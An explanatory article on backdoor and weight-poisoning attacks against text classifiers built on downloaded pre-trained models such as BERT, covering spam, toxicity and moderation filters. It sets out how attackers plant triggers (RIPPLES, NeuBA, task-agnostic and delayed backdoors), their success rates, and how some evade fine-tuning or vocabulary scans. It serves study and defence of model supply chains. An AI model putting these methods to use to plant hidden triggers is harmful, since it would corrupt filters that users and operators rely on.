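# Text classifiers at risk from manipulated pre-trained models: content filters, spam and fraud detection, essay grading, and legal and medical screening

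## The systems, the models under them and the warning of 2020

A text classifier is a program that gives text a label or a score. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and websites use them to hold back abusive comments. Other classifiers grade essays, look for signs of fraud in written reports, or pick out relevant legal documents or medical records. Developers commonly start from a language model that somebody else has trained on general text and published for download.

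Building a classifier on a downloaded pre-trained model carries a security risk. Whoever tampers with the published model can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a word, phrase or style of the attacker's choosing. A spam filter built on the tampered model would work normally, except that it would let through messages containing the attacker's word. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) showed that such a backdoor can survive the extra training that builders do after the download, and they named the kinds of system they thought were exposed.

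### From words to a decision

Suppose an email arrives that reads "You have won a prize, click here to claim it". The steps a classifier takes to identify it as junk depend on its underlying model. The steps here are those of BERT, a Google language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018).

The program first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds numbers that encode the token's position. In the smaller of BERT's two main versions, each list is 768 numbers long. Twelve layers of calculation then revise every list using all the others, so "claim" ends up with different numbers beside "prize" than beside "insurance". Training sets the values of the model's weights, the roughly 110 million numbers that govern the calculation.

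BERT also puts an extra marker, which stands for no word, in front of every text. After the last layer, the marker's list of numbers serves as a summary of the whole message. An output layer multiplies this summary by one set of weights per label and so arrives at a raw score for each, say 3.2 for "spam" and −0.8 for "not spam". A standard function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

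P(spam) = e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.98

The operator must still choose a threshold above which mail goes to the spam folder. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while 0.95 sends only the first. An operator who worries about losing legitimate mail (false positives) will set the threshold high and accept more spam in the inbox (false negatives). The prize message, at 0.98, counts as spam at either threshold. To get it into the inbox, an attacker has to bring its score below the threshold, and the mail program cannot determine why a score is low.

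The simplest classifiers choose between two labels. A program that sorts news by topic might have four, and an essay grader can output a mark on a scale. These programs can all use the same underlying layers, with a different output layer on top.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT's weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, called pre-training, Devlin and colleagues trained the network on unlabelled text: 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from English Wikipedia. They picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the weights until the network became good at restoring the originals. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence had followed another in the source. After pre-training, the model contains a good deal of information about how English works, but it still has no information about which emails are spam.

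The second round is fine-tuning. A builder loads the pre-trained weights, adds an output layer and continues training on labelled examples of one task. For a filter with two labels, the new layer holds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. The other 110 million or so start with the values in the downloaded file, so it matters who made that file, even though fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights.

Pre-trained models appeal to developers mostly because adapting one to a task takes much less computing than training one from scratch. Starting from the pre-trained model, anyone could reproduce all the results in the BERT paper within an hour on a single Cloud TPU (a Google chip for machine learning) or in a few hours on a graphics card. Some of the tasks had only a few thousand labelled examples. Kurita and colleagues called pre-training a large model oneself "computationally prohibitive".

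A builder in 2026 could skip fine-tuning and ask a large commercial model, in a prompt, whether a message is spam. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared the two approaches on four standard datasets using F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On short film reviews, a fine-tuned BERT scored 94.42 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a few worked examples in the prompt, scored 94.41. On news topics the best fine-tuned model led by about three points, and on long film reviews the best prompted model led by less than two. Stronger commercial models have come out since, so these scores may have shifted. The difference in cost was much larger. Classifying a million short reviews cost about $8 with BERT and about $600 with Claude, so a company that sorts millions of messages a day has an obvious reason to stay with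 the small model.

Prompting would also leave the company relying on a model that someone else trained. The difference is that the provider runs the model on its own machines and the company never handles the weights.

Builders who do want the weights mostly get them from a model hub, a public site for sharing models. The main hub, Hugging Face, counted 13 million users and more than two million public models in its spring report, and noted that users increasingly publish their own fine-tuned versions (Hugging Face, 2026). In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the site's downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Among the most popular models, text encoders (the family to which BERT belongs) accounted for 43.4 per cent of downloads in 2023 and 32.8 per cent in 2025. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, because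 automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody then runs.

Their figures on who publishes the models are more relevant to tampering. Models published by companies accounted for 69.2 per cent of downloads up to 2022 and 37.0 per cent in 2025, while the share for models published by individual users rose from 16.5 to 38.7 per cent. A builder is therefore more likely than before to be trusting an account with no company behind it, though this is not evidence that the individuals are dishonest.

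### What a backdoor does, in numbers

A small email provider might download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it into a spam filter. If the person who uploaded the model had secretly altered it, the filter could label any message containing the made-up word "brelvic" as "not spam". That word is the trigger, and "not spam", the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present, is the target label.

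Before switching the filter on, the provider tries it on 1,000 emails, half of them spam. It labels 490 of the 500 spam messages and 495 of the 500 legitimate ones correctly. This is its clean performance, the accuracy (or F1 score) on ordinary inputs without a trigger, and at 98.5 per cent it looks fine. Now the attacker adds "brelvic" to each of the 500 spam messages, and 460 of them come out as "not spam". The share of triggered inputs from outside the target label that the model moves to the target label is the label flip rate:

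label flip rate = 460 / 500 = 92%

Even an untampered model will have a label flip rate above zero, because it makes ordinary mistakes, so any reported rate needs this baseline beside it. With no trigger present, the filter in the example missed 10 of the 500 spam messages (2 per cent), so the backdoor accounts for about 90 of the 92 percentage points. In the tests by Kurita and colleagues, an untampered classifier of film reviews had a rate of 4.2 per cent.

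In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat clean accuracy and label flip rate as the standard pair of measures for text classification. Other researchers call label flip rate the attack success rate. An attacker needs both to be high. If clean accuracy fell, the provider would discard the model, but as long as it stays high, the test that builders normally run gives them no reason for suspicion.

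The choice of trigger matters for the same reason. A common word such as "the" would activate the backdoor in unrelated messages, where somebody would notice, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite it. Kurita and colleagues therefore used rare strings like "cf" and "bb". Later attacks in the research literature avoid odd words that a reader could spot. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) includes a short history of these methods, some of which use a writing style or a particular sentence structure as the trigger. Researchers also still study small classifiers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests ten kinds of text backdoor against BERT and two of its close relatives, on sentiment, toxicity and news topics.

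### Three ways to beat the same filter

A spammer can get the prize message into people's inboxes without a backdoor, but accounts of attacks on classifiers often fail to distinguish between methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, separates attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by what the attacker controls.

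The spammer could alter the message instead of the filter, writing "pr1ze" for "prize" and trying variants until one scores below the threshold. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. It exploits weaknesses the model already had, which the spammer has to find.

In data poisoning, the spammer slips chosen examples into the provider's training data. If the provider trains on messages that users have marked as safe, the spammer might open accounts and mark as safe a few thousand messages that contain "brelvic". Data poisoning can plant a backdoor this way, or it can just make the filter less accurate.

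Weight poisoning means altering the weights of a model that others will download and fine-tune. Vassilev and colleagues use the broader term model poisoning for any attack in which the adversary controls the model's parameters, and they list models supplied by outside parties as one setting where it occurs. The spammer doesn't need access to the provider's data or computers, but the provider must choose the altered model.

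Data poisoning and weight poisoning are easy to confuse because an attacker normally makes poisoned weights by training on poisoned examples. Data poisoning puts such examples in the provider's training data, whereas in weight poisoning they stay on the attacker's machine and the provider's data can be clean. A provider who inspected every training message would therefore find "brelvic" only in the data-poisoning case.

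Adversarial examples can look just like triggers. Researchers have found short phrases that push an untampered classifier towards one answer on a wide range of inputs. Kurita and colleagues distinguish searching for such a phrase while the weights stay fixed from weight poisoning, in which the attacker chooses the phrase and changes the weights.

### The systems named in 2020

Kurita and colleagues released their paper in April 2020 and presented it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In the introduction they argue that the attack has serious implications because language technology is already at work in several sensitive places. They cite one source for each:

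- For content filters, *Introducing the False Positive*, a blog post of 2017 by Adams, Dixon and Vivekanandan.
- For fraud detection, *Financial statement fraud detection using text mining*, a journal article of 2012 by Rajan and Gill.
- For essay grading, *Contrasting automated and human scoring of essays*, which Zhang wrote in 2013 for a series from the testing organisation ETS.
- For legal filtering, *How Casetext Uses Artificial Intelligence*, a company blog post of 2019 by Qadrud-Din.
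- For medical filtering, a systematic review of 2016 by Ford, Carroll and colleagues, on finding cases of disease through the text of electronic medical records.

The list does not name spam filters, but they filter content, and spam detection was one of the three tasks in the paper's experiments.

Four of the five sources predate BERT, which appeared in October 2018. They can show that people were using software to screen text for fraud or to grade essays, but not that the software ran on a model like BERT. It may still have used pre-trained components, since developers had been loading ready-made word embeddings into their programs for years before 2018. But the attack in the paper targets a whole pre-trained network that the victim then fine-tunes, and a source from 2012 or 2013 is poor evidence that a system was built that way.

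Elsewhere in the introduction, the authors give three examples of fine-tuned pre-trained models in real use, all from 2019 posts: Nayak's on Google's search engine, Zhu's on Microsoft's Bing, and Qadrud-Din's on Casetext. Of these, they cite only the Casetext post for the systems they call exposed, which do not include search engines. Google's search engine is a weak illustration of the danger anyway, because Google trained BERT itself.

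The 2020 warning about manipulating these systems refers to pre-trained models "already deployed or being used in the near future", so its list is partly a forecast. The forecast was reasonable because fine-tuning was cheap and accurate, and organisations with text to sort had good reason to adopt it. Five years later, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that organisations increasingly rely on pre-trained models and become more vulnerable to planted backdoors as they do. This general trend does not show what any particular essay grader or fraud detector runs on.

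The attack of 2020 could apply to any system on the list that now runs on a model its operator did not train. Such a system has not necessarily been poisoned, and an attacker may not have an easy way to get a trigger into the text it classifies. If the operator trained the whole model itself, an outsider cannot use a tampered download to cheat the system and would have to use data poisoning or adversarial examples instead.

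## How a poisoned model keeps its backdoor after fine-tuning

An attacker who has hidden the trigger "brelvic" in a published model loses control of the model once someone downloads it. The email provider fine-tunes it on its own labelled messages, which adjusts all the weights, including those that produce the backdoor. The provider's messages don't contain "brelvic", so nothing in this training maintains the link between the word and the label "not spam", and the link may gradually disappear. Neural networks tend to lose what they learned on one task when they are trained on another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

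In most earlier backdoor attacks, the attacker poisoned the finished model that the victim would run, so the backdoor didn't have to survive further training. Kurita and colleagues wanted to plant the backdoor earlier, in the pre-trained model, and have it survive the victim's fine-tuning.

### The attacker's problem as a formula

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The victim wants a low fine-tuning loss, L_FT, which measures errors on ordinary labelled examples. The attacker wants a low poisoning loss, L_P, which is small when the model gives the target label to text that contains the trigger. If θ stands for the published weights and FT(θ) for the weights after the victim has fine-tuned them, the attacker's aim is

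θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ))

Here "arg min" means the values of θ that make the expression after it as small as possible, and θ_P is the name for those poisoned weights. What counts is the poisoning loss after fine-tuning, whatever it was on the day of publication. The poisoned model must also end up about as good at the victim's task as an untampered one would, or the victim will notice:

L_FT(FT(θ_P)) ≈ L_FT(FT(θ))

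Fine-tuning is itself a search for a low loss, so the attacker's formula contains one minimisation inside another:

θ_P = arg min L_P(arg min L_FT(θ))

Mathematicians call this bi-level optimisation, and it is hard to do directly. To test each small change to the published weights, the attacker would have to run the victim's whole fine-tuning and measure the result. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's settings and may not have the victim's data.

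A cruder method is to ignore the victim's later fine-tuning, train on poisoned examples until L_P is low, and publish the result. Kurita and colleagues call this BadNet, after a 2017 attack on image classifiers, and use it as their baseline. Fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor, or the poisoned training may damage what the model had learnt about language, so the victim gets a bad classifier and discards it.

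### RIPPLe: a penalty on opposing gradients

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the program calculates the gradient of the loss, written ∇L, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. The learning rate, η, sets how far. After one step of the victim's fine-tuning, the weights have moved from θ_P to θ_P − η∇L_FT(θ_P), and the poisoning loss has changed by approximately

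−η ∇L_P(θ_P)ᵀ ∇L_FT(θ_P)

The raised T indicates an inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other.

Suppose a model has only two weights and a poisoning gradient of (2, 1). If the fine-tuning gradient is (1, 1), the dot product of the two is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, one fine-tuning step by the victim lowers the poisoning loss by about 0.3, so the victim unknowingly strengthens the backdoor. If the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 1), the dot product is −1, and the step raises the poisoning loss by about 0.1.

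An attacker would like to avoid the second situation. The method that Kurita and colleagues propose, Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning or RIPPLe, adds a penalty for it. The attacker minimises

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ)ᵀ ∇L_FT(θ))

The "max" term takes the larger of its two entries. When the gradients agree, it is zero and the attacker just trains the backdoor. When they conflict, it equals the size of the conflict (1 in the example). The attacker picks the number λ, which sets how heavily the conflict counts. This should produce weights where the backdoor works and the victim's next step will not undo it.

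This shortcut is not guaranteed to work, so only experiments could show whether it was good enough. It accounts for only one small step of fine-tuning, while real fine-tuning takes thousands, and it leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. The attacker also has to estimate the victim's gradient, which requires the victim's data or similar data.

### RIPPLES: new embeddings for rare words

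The attack also relies on the triggers being rare. When a word hardly ever appears in the victim's data, the gradient for its embedding is close to zero, so fine-tuning barely changes the embedding the attacker created.

Before applying RIPPLe, the attacker therefore replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words associated with the target label. For film reviews, these included "great", "excellent" and "wonderful". The poisoned training then starts with the string "cf" already represented as a blend of words of praise. Kurita and colleagues call the replacement embedding surgery and the combined method RIPPLES.

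### The tests on BERT

The experiments covered three tasks. For sentiment, the victim fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and the attacker's target label was "positive". For toxicity, the data were social media posts from OffensEval, and the target was "not toxic". For spam, the data were emails from the energy company Enron, and the target was "not spam".

Kurita and colleagues scaled the number of triggers to the average length of the text. They inserted one into each film-review sentence (11 words on average), three into each post (32 words) and 30 into each email (328 words), so about one word in twelve of the altered text was a trigger in all three tasks. Many of the Enron emails are chains of several messages, so a single message in a chain would have contained fewer than 30 triggers.

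The simulated victim then adjusted all the weights in three passes through clean training data. The attacker did not know the victim's settings. In one version of the test, the attacker had the victim's training data, as could happen when a builder uses a public dataset. In the other, the attacker had only proxy data, a public dataset for a similar task. The table gives the results for RIPPLES, with flip rates and accuracy in per cent and F1 in points out of 100.

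| Task and clean measure | Attacker's data | Flip rate, untampered | Flip rate, RIPPLES | Clean score, untampered | Clean score, RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | Victim's own | 4.2 | 100 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment (accuracy) | IMDb, Yelp or Amazon reviews | 4.2 | 100 | 92.9 | 92.2 to 92.4 |
| Toxicity (F1) | Victim's own | 7.3 | 100 | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Toxicity (F1) | Jigsaw comments | 7.3 | 96.7 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
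| Toxicity (F1) | Another set of Twitter posts | 7.3 | 100 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| Spam (F1) | Victim's own | 0.4 | 57.8 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Spam (F1) | Ling-Spam emails | 0.4 | 60.5 | 99.0 | 68.8 |

The backdoor was close to perfect on sentiment classification. The classifier gave one scathing review a 0.1 per cent chance of being positive, and inserting "cf" raised that to 100 per cent. The trigger's position in the sentence made no difference in five repeated runs. But sentiment was also easy to attack. The crude BadNet method also flipped 100 per cent, both with the victim's own data and with the Yelp and Amazon reviews, though it reduced clean accuracy slightly more. It failed only with the IMDb reviews, where it flipped 14.5 per cent and accuracy dropped to 83.1 per cent. With the same reviews, RIPPLe on its own flipped 99.8 per cent, with an accuracy of 92.7 per cent.

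The new methods made a bigger difference on toxicity. With proxy data, BadNet flipped 74.2 or 79.5 per cent of the toxic posts, depending on the dataset, and RIPPLe flipped 80.4 or 87.1. Embedding surgery raised this to 96.7 or 100. The clean scores stayed within a point of the untampered model's, so a moderator who tested the finished filter on ordinary posts would have had no reason to reject it.

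Real names can also serve as triggers. Kurita and colleagues repeated the sentiment test with the names of five technology companies (Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia). The names made the model classify every negative review as positive, while its accuracy on reviews without triggers was 92 per cent. They suggest that an institution could use this to tilt opinion-tracking software in its own favour. However, the test favoured the attacker, who had the victim's own data, and film reviews rarely mention these companies. In business news or product reviews, the names would appear in the victim's training text, sometimes next to complaints, and fine-tuning would have more opportunity to change how the model responds to them.

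### Spam, the weakest result

Spam was the hardest of the three tasks to attack. RIPPLES got only 57.8 per cent of the spam labelled "not spam", even when the attacker had the victim's own data and put 30 triggers into each item. The tampering was well hidden, since the filter's F1 score on clean data was 98.8, against 99.0 for an untampered filter.

The other methods did not produce a usable backdoor. RIPPLe without embedding surgery flipped 0.4 per cent, the same rate as the untampered filter. BadNet flipped 97.1 per cent, but no provider would use the resulting filter because its clean F1 was 41.0, in the range that a filter gets by giving every email the same label.

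With proxy data, RIPPLES appears to do slightly better, at 60.5 per cent, but its clean F1 of 68.8 would expose the attack immediately. One reason for the weak result may be that legitimate mail looks different in every organisation, while praise for a film and praise for a restaurant share many words. In the lists of replacement words, those that marked an email as legitimate included "language" and "linguistics" for Ling-Spam, which comes from a mailing list for linguists, and "vince", "louise" and "2001" for the Enron emails.

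Kurita and colleagues think the attack struggled because spam contains strong, clear signals, such as repeated mentions of drugs or get-rich-quick schemes, which the trigger has to outweigh. This seems plausible. Dilution of the trigger in long texts is not an obvious alternative explanation, because the share of trigger words was about the same as in the other tasks. The researchers also had to reduce the penalty λ from 0.1 to 0.00001, because the model never learnt the backdoor at the normal strength. They chose the new value using held-out Enron emails, so even the attacker with proxy data got some help from the victim's dataset.

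The paper's conclusion gives success rates "as high as 100%", even without the victim's data or settings. That is correct for sentiment and toxicity classification. For spam, the only attack that a victim might not have noticed required the victim's data and succeeded on 57.8 per cent of messages. An untampered filter let through 0.4 per cent of the same messages, so the attack might still be useful to a spammer, but it falls far short of giving control over the filter.

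### When the victim trains differently

All these results depend on how the victim fine-tunes. Kurita and colleagues varied the fine-tuning settings one at a time on sentiment classification, with an attacker who had the victim's data. Changing the training algorithm or adding weight decay, a common technique for keeping weights small, did not affect the flip rate. Using a smaller batch, or fewer examples per step, lowered it only to 99.7 per cent. But raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut it from 100 to 65.0 per cent.

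The formula behind RIPPLe offers a likely explanation. It is accurate for small steps, and a higher learning rate means bigger ones.

When the victim fine-tuned with both the higher learning rate and the smaller batch, RIPPLES flipped 63.1 per cent of the negative reviews if the attacker had the victim's data and between 50.0 and 55.8 per cent with proxy data, compared with 6.3 per cent for an untampered model. RIPPLES combines embedding surgery and RIPPLe, which on their own flipped 38.6 and 50.5 per cent respectively with the victim's data. Raising the attacker's learning rate to match the victim's did not help.

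The authors suggest that victims could protect themselves by fine-tuning at a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down. As a defence this has obvious limits:

- A backdoor that works half the time is still a backdoor.
- The untampered sentiment classifier lost two points of accuracy under the harsher settings. For XLNet, a relative of BERT, the flip rate fell further, to between 28 and 40 per cent, but the untampered model lost 8.5 points.
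- On toxicity the attack held up much better, at 81.7 to 100 per cent.
- On spam, training broke down at any rate above 0.00002, so the victim could not use this defence at all.

### Backdoors that need no knowledge of the task

RIPPLES requires the attacker to guess which task the victim will use the model for. An attacker who poisons a model for spam filtering gains little if the people who download it use it to sort news. In 2021, two research groups removed this requirement by changing what the trigger controls.

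BERT's output layer works only from the list of numbers that summarises the text. If a trigger makes the model produce the same preset list whatever the rest of the text contains, the output layer has to give the same label every time. The attacker doesn't need to know what the labels are. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, built such an attack and named it NeuBA, for neuron-level backdoor attack. They continued BERT's pre-training with two losses added together:

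L = L_PT + L_BD

L_PT is the ordinary pre-training loss, which keeps the model good at language. L_BD measures how far the summary of a triggered text is from the preset list.

This generality leaves the attacker with some uncertainty, because the victim's output layer starts from random values and nobody can know in advance which label a preset list will lead to. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by planting six triggers, rare symbols such as "⊗", with lists that are far apart. Once the victim's system is running, the attacker can try each symbol and see which label it produces. With only two labels, there is a good chance that at least one trigger leads to each.

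The reported results were much stronger than those of 2020, especially for spam. With a single trigger in each text, the poisoned model labelled 99.9 per cent of toxic posts as not toxic and 99.2 per cent of Enron spam as not spam. It also labelled 91.9 per cent of harmless posts as toxic and 92.5 per cent of legitimate emails as spam. On texts without the trigger, it matched an untampered BERT, scoring 80.7 for toxicity and 98.7 for spam. On RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time in all four cases.

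These figures are for the best of the six triggers for each label, averaged over five rounds of fine-tuning. Reporting the best trigger is defensible because an attacker who can test the finished system can pick it, but the figures are a poor guide to how well a typical trigger works. The results also varied from round to round, and the 92.5 per cent for legitimate emails has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

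Like RIPPLES, NeuBA was sensitive to the victim's training. Its success rate fell markedly on all three text tasks as the learning rate rose. The attack also depended on the trigger being absent from the victim's data. When Zhang and colleagues used trigger words that appeared in the Enron training emails, the average success rate on that task was below 20 per cent. Resetting the part of BERT that prepares the summary for the output layer cut the success rate for spam from 99.2 to 26.7 per cent, though one of the two rates for toxicity stayed at 75.9 per cent.

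Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, used the same principle with a different training method. They kept an untouched copy of the pre-trained model and trained the poisoned model to reproduce the copy's output on ordinary text. On triggered text, they trained it to give the preset list as its summary and to match the copy in the rest of its output.

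They also tested whether the backdoor sits in the model's embeddings or its layers. A triggered text still produced the preset list when they combined a clean model's embeddings with the poisoned model's twelve layers, but not when they combined poisoned embeddings with clean layers. RIPPLES, by contrast, relies partly on altered embeddings. In the poisoned model's later layers, the marker that collects the summary put most of its weight on the trigger, while in a clean model it gave the same word almost none.

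#### Spam again

Shen and colleagues argued that a flip rate depends too much on how many triggers the tester inserts. They instead measured an attack's success by the smallest number of insertions needed to change a text's label, where a lower number means a more effective attack.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Insertions needed, Shen and colleagues | Insertions needed, RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
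| SST-2 (film reviews) | 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 299 | 1.53 | 4.03 |
| OffensEval (toxicity) | 38 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Enron (spam) | 327 | 5.02 | 9.30 |
| Ling-Spam (spam) | 884 | 6.17 | 8.85 |

The comparison is biased against RIPPLES, the older method, because Shen and colleagues poisoned all their RIPPLES models for sentiment and then fine-tuned them for other tasks, whereas Kurita and colleagues had prepared a separate model for each task. The last column therefore measures how well a sentiment backdoor transfers to other tasks.

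The newer attack needed 1.53 trigger insertions for an IMDb review and 5.02 for an Enron email, although the reviews are nearly as long as the emails. Length can't explain this gap, which is consistent with the 2020 explanation that spam has unusually strong signals of its own. An attacker would still prefer five triggers to 30. But these counts can't be converted into flip rates, and they don't distinguish spam classified as legitimate from legitimate email classified as spam.

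The same paper retests NeuBA and finds average success rates well below the near-perfect scores reported earlier. Shen and colleagues downloaded the poisoned model that NeuBA's makers had put on Hugging Face, and also rebuilt the attack in two versions. They placed each of the six triggers at the start of a text and averaged the results. Average success was 31.0 per cent for the downloaded model and 30.6 and 36.1 per cent for the rebuilt ones, compared with 78.3 per cent for their own method. In the downloaded model, one trigger worked 98.7 per cent of the time and the other five less than 30 per cent each. The two papers do not necessarily conflict, because an attacker with six triggers may well have one that works even when the average over all six is low.

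A targeted attack is harder when the classifier has more labels. With eight triggers, Shen and colleagues could reach an average of 95 per cent of the labels in a news dataset with four topics, but only 67.8 per cent in a dataset with nine categories. An attacker who wants one particular label out of nine may not have a trigger for it.

#### How much training it takes to forget

Both 2021 groups assumed that the victim had a modest dataset. Shen and colleagues normally fine-tuned on 8,000 examples, but they also tested larger sets of up to 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers began to weaken only beyond 128,000 examples, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Repeated passes over the same data weakened the attack much less. Over 25 passes, the number of trigger insertions needed rose at first and then levelled off.

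Most text classification datasets on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples, according to the paper, so a builder who fine-tunes on one of them would probably not erase the backdoor by accident. A large email provider with millions of labelled messages is in a better position than a small forum that trains its own comment filter. But the experiment covered only one attack and one task, so it doesn't establish half a million examples as a general safety limit.

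Shen and colleagues also found evidence against the common assumption that triggers must be rare. When they used "the" as a trigger, the backdoor survived even though the word appeared 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data, and activating it took an average of 1.72 insertions. Ordinary uses of "the" did not activate it, because the model produced the preset list only when the word appeared often enough in one text. Words that mattered to the task were much less effective as triggers after fine-tuning. In sentiment analysis, it took 8.40 insertions of "great" and 14.8 of "bad" to change the label. A trigger's relevance to the victim's task may therefore predict whether fine-tuning will erase it better than its frequency does, although the NeuBA results on words from the Enron emails suggest the opposite. The two attacks differ in several respects, and neither paper establishes which difference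 explains the conflicting results.

### Side effects on other tasks

Later research has examined what happens when a backdoor made for one task ends up in a model for another. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the makers of NeuBA, call the consequences "backdoor complications" in *The Ripple Effect*. They tested four pre-trained models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5) on 16 text classification datasets.

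Suppose an attacker poisons a model so that it classifies any text containing the word "Trump" as toxic. Someone then downloads the model and fine-tunes it to sort news by topic. That task has no "toxic" label, but the trigger still distorts the model's internal representation of the text, so articles about Trump might all be labeled "Sports". A user who noticed this would suspect a problem with the model.

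To measure the effect, the researchers planted a backdoor for sentiment or news topics, fine-tuned the model for an unrelated task, and ran the test texts twice, once as they were and once with the trigger in place of the first word. They then compared how often each label came up, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Q(x) is the share of clean texts that receive label x, P(x) is the share of triggered texts that receive it, and the sum runs over all the labels. If the trigger changes nothing, D is zero. In one test on tweets about disasters, a classifier divided the clean tweets evenly between its two labels and gave 98.8 per cent of the triggered ones the same label:

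D = 0.988 × ln(0.988 / 0.5) + 0.012 × ln(0.012 / 0.5) ≈ 0.63

Divergences above 0.5 were common. In one test, the researchers took a BERT model with a sentiment backdoor and fine-tuned it to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories. It put 6.09 per cent of the clean entries under "Animal", but 99.88 per cent of those that began with "Trump". A sentiment backdoor also affected a filter for spam text messages, with a divergence of 1.14 on BERT. On BART, however, a backdoor with the target "positive" had almost no effect on the same spam task, with a divergence of 0.0015.

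The change in labels might expose the attacker, but only if somebody sees text that contains the trigger. People would see "Trump" every day but might never see a string like "cf", and attackers in 2020 and 2021 mostly used triggers like "cf". Zhang and colleagues measured how the labels changed but did not test whether users noticed.

They also fine-tuned less of the model than in the earlier experiments. They trained only the new output layer and left the poisoned model's own weights unchanged, reasoning that users often lack the computing power to train more. Kurita and colleagues had let the victim adjust all the weights. Full fine-tuning might well reduce both the side effects and the backdoor.

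An attacker can also suppress the trigger's effects on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained the backdoor together with four other classification tasks, in which they inserted the trigger but kept the correct labels. The model thus learnt to ignore the trigger outside the target task. On BERT, the divergence for spam text messages fell from 1.14 to 0.06, although this task was not among the four. With "Trump" as the trigger, the sentiment backdoor still worked at least 99.5 per cent of the time. Clean accuracy fell by under one point for most models, but by up to 4.4 points for GPT-2.

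The narrower backdoor still carried over to closely related tasks. When the researchers trained it on long film reviews and then moved the model to the short reviews of SST-2, it flipped the classification of 61.5 to 96.1 per cent of the texts, depending on the model and the target label.

NeuBA and the attack of Shen and colleagues are meant to disturb every task, so this correction would defeat them. The attacker has to choose between a backdoor that works in whatever the victim builds but is visible wherever the trigger appears, and one that has no visible effect until somebody builds the right kind of classifier.

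### Delayed backdoors

All the attacks described so far take effect the first time the trigger appears. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of BERT that counts the triggered texts it has processed. It behaves almost normally until the count reaches a number the attacker sets, 500 in the main tests. After that, it adds a large bonus to the target label's score whenever the trigger appears.

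Once the threshold had passed, 99.8 per cent of triggered texts in OffensEval received the target label, as did 98.7 per cent in SST-2. Clean accuracy on OffensEval was 84.6 per cent, compared with 85.2 for an untampered model. Before the threshold, the attack succeeded only a few times, always after the 400th trigger. A check that tries one word at a time, such as the vocabulary scan Kurita and colleagues proposed in 2020, could easily find nothing during this period.

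The paper argues that a delay would let attackers use everyday words as triggers, since the words could appear hundreds of times without setting off the backdoor. It does not test this. Its experiments used pairs of rare strings such as "cf" and "bb", because the usual measures aren't meaningful when the trigger appears in most ordinary text.

Ding and colleagues also report no test of whether the backdoor survives a victim's fine-tuning. They expect it to, citing earlier research on backdoors in a model's structure. The counter is extra program logic attached to the model, and the weights alone cannot reproduce it, so a builder who copied only the weights into a standard BERT program would leave the counter behind. In the prototype, the count also resets to zero whenever the operator reloads the model.

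## Moderation of comments and chat

For content filters, Kurita and colleagues cited a post by Adams, Dixon and Vivekanandan. It was the first post on *The False Positive*, a blog started in September 2017 by Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company. Jigsaw was then answering complaints of bias in Perspective, its service for scoring the toxicity of comments (Fortune, 2017). Perspective illustrates large-scale automated moderation well, but it is a poor example of exposure to weight poisoning because Jigsaw trained its own model. Several newer filters do depend on another company's model, and one of them checks the chat on a platform that carries billions of messages a day.

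### Perspective

A website sent Perspective a comment and got back a score between 0 and 1. Nieman Lab reported at the launch in 2017 that Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one likely to make people leave a discussion. The first version was trained on hundreds of thousands of comments that human reviewers had labelled.

Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which announced the launch of Perspective, left publishers to decide how to use the score. They could, for example, send high-scoring comments to a moderator or show writers the score as they typed. The New York Times tested an early version. Its staff read every comment before publication, about 11,000 a day, and the paper could open comments on only about a tenth of its articles. By February 2021, Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021).

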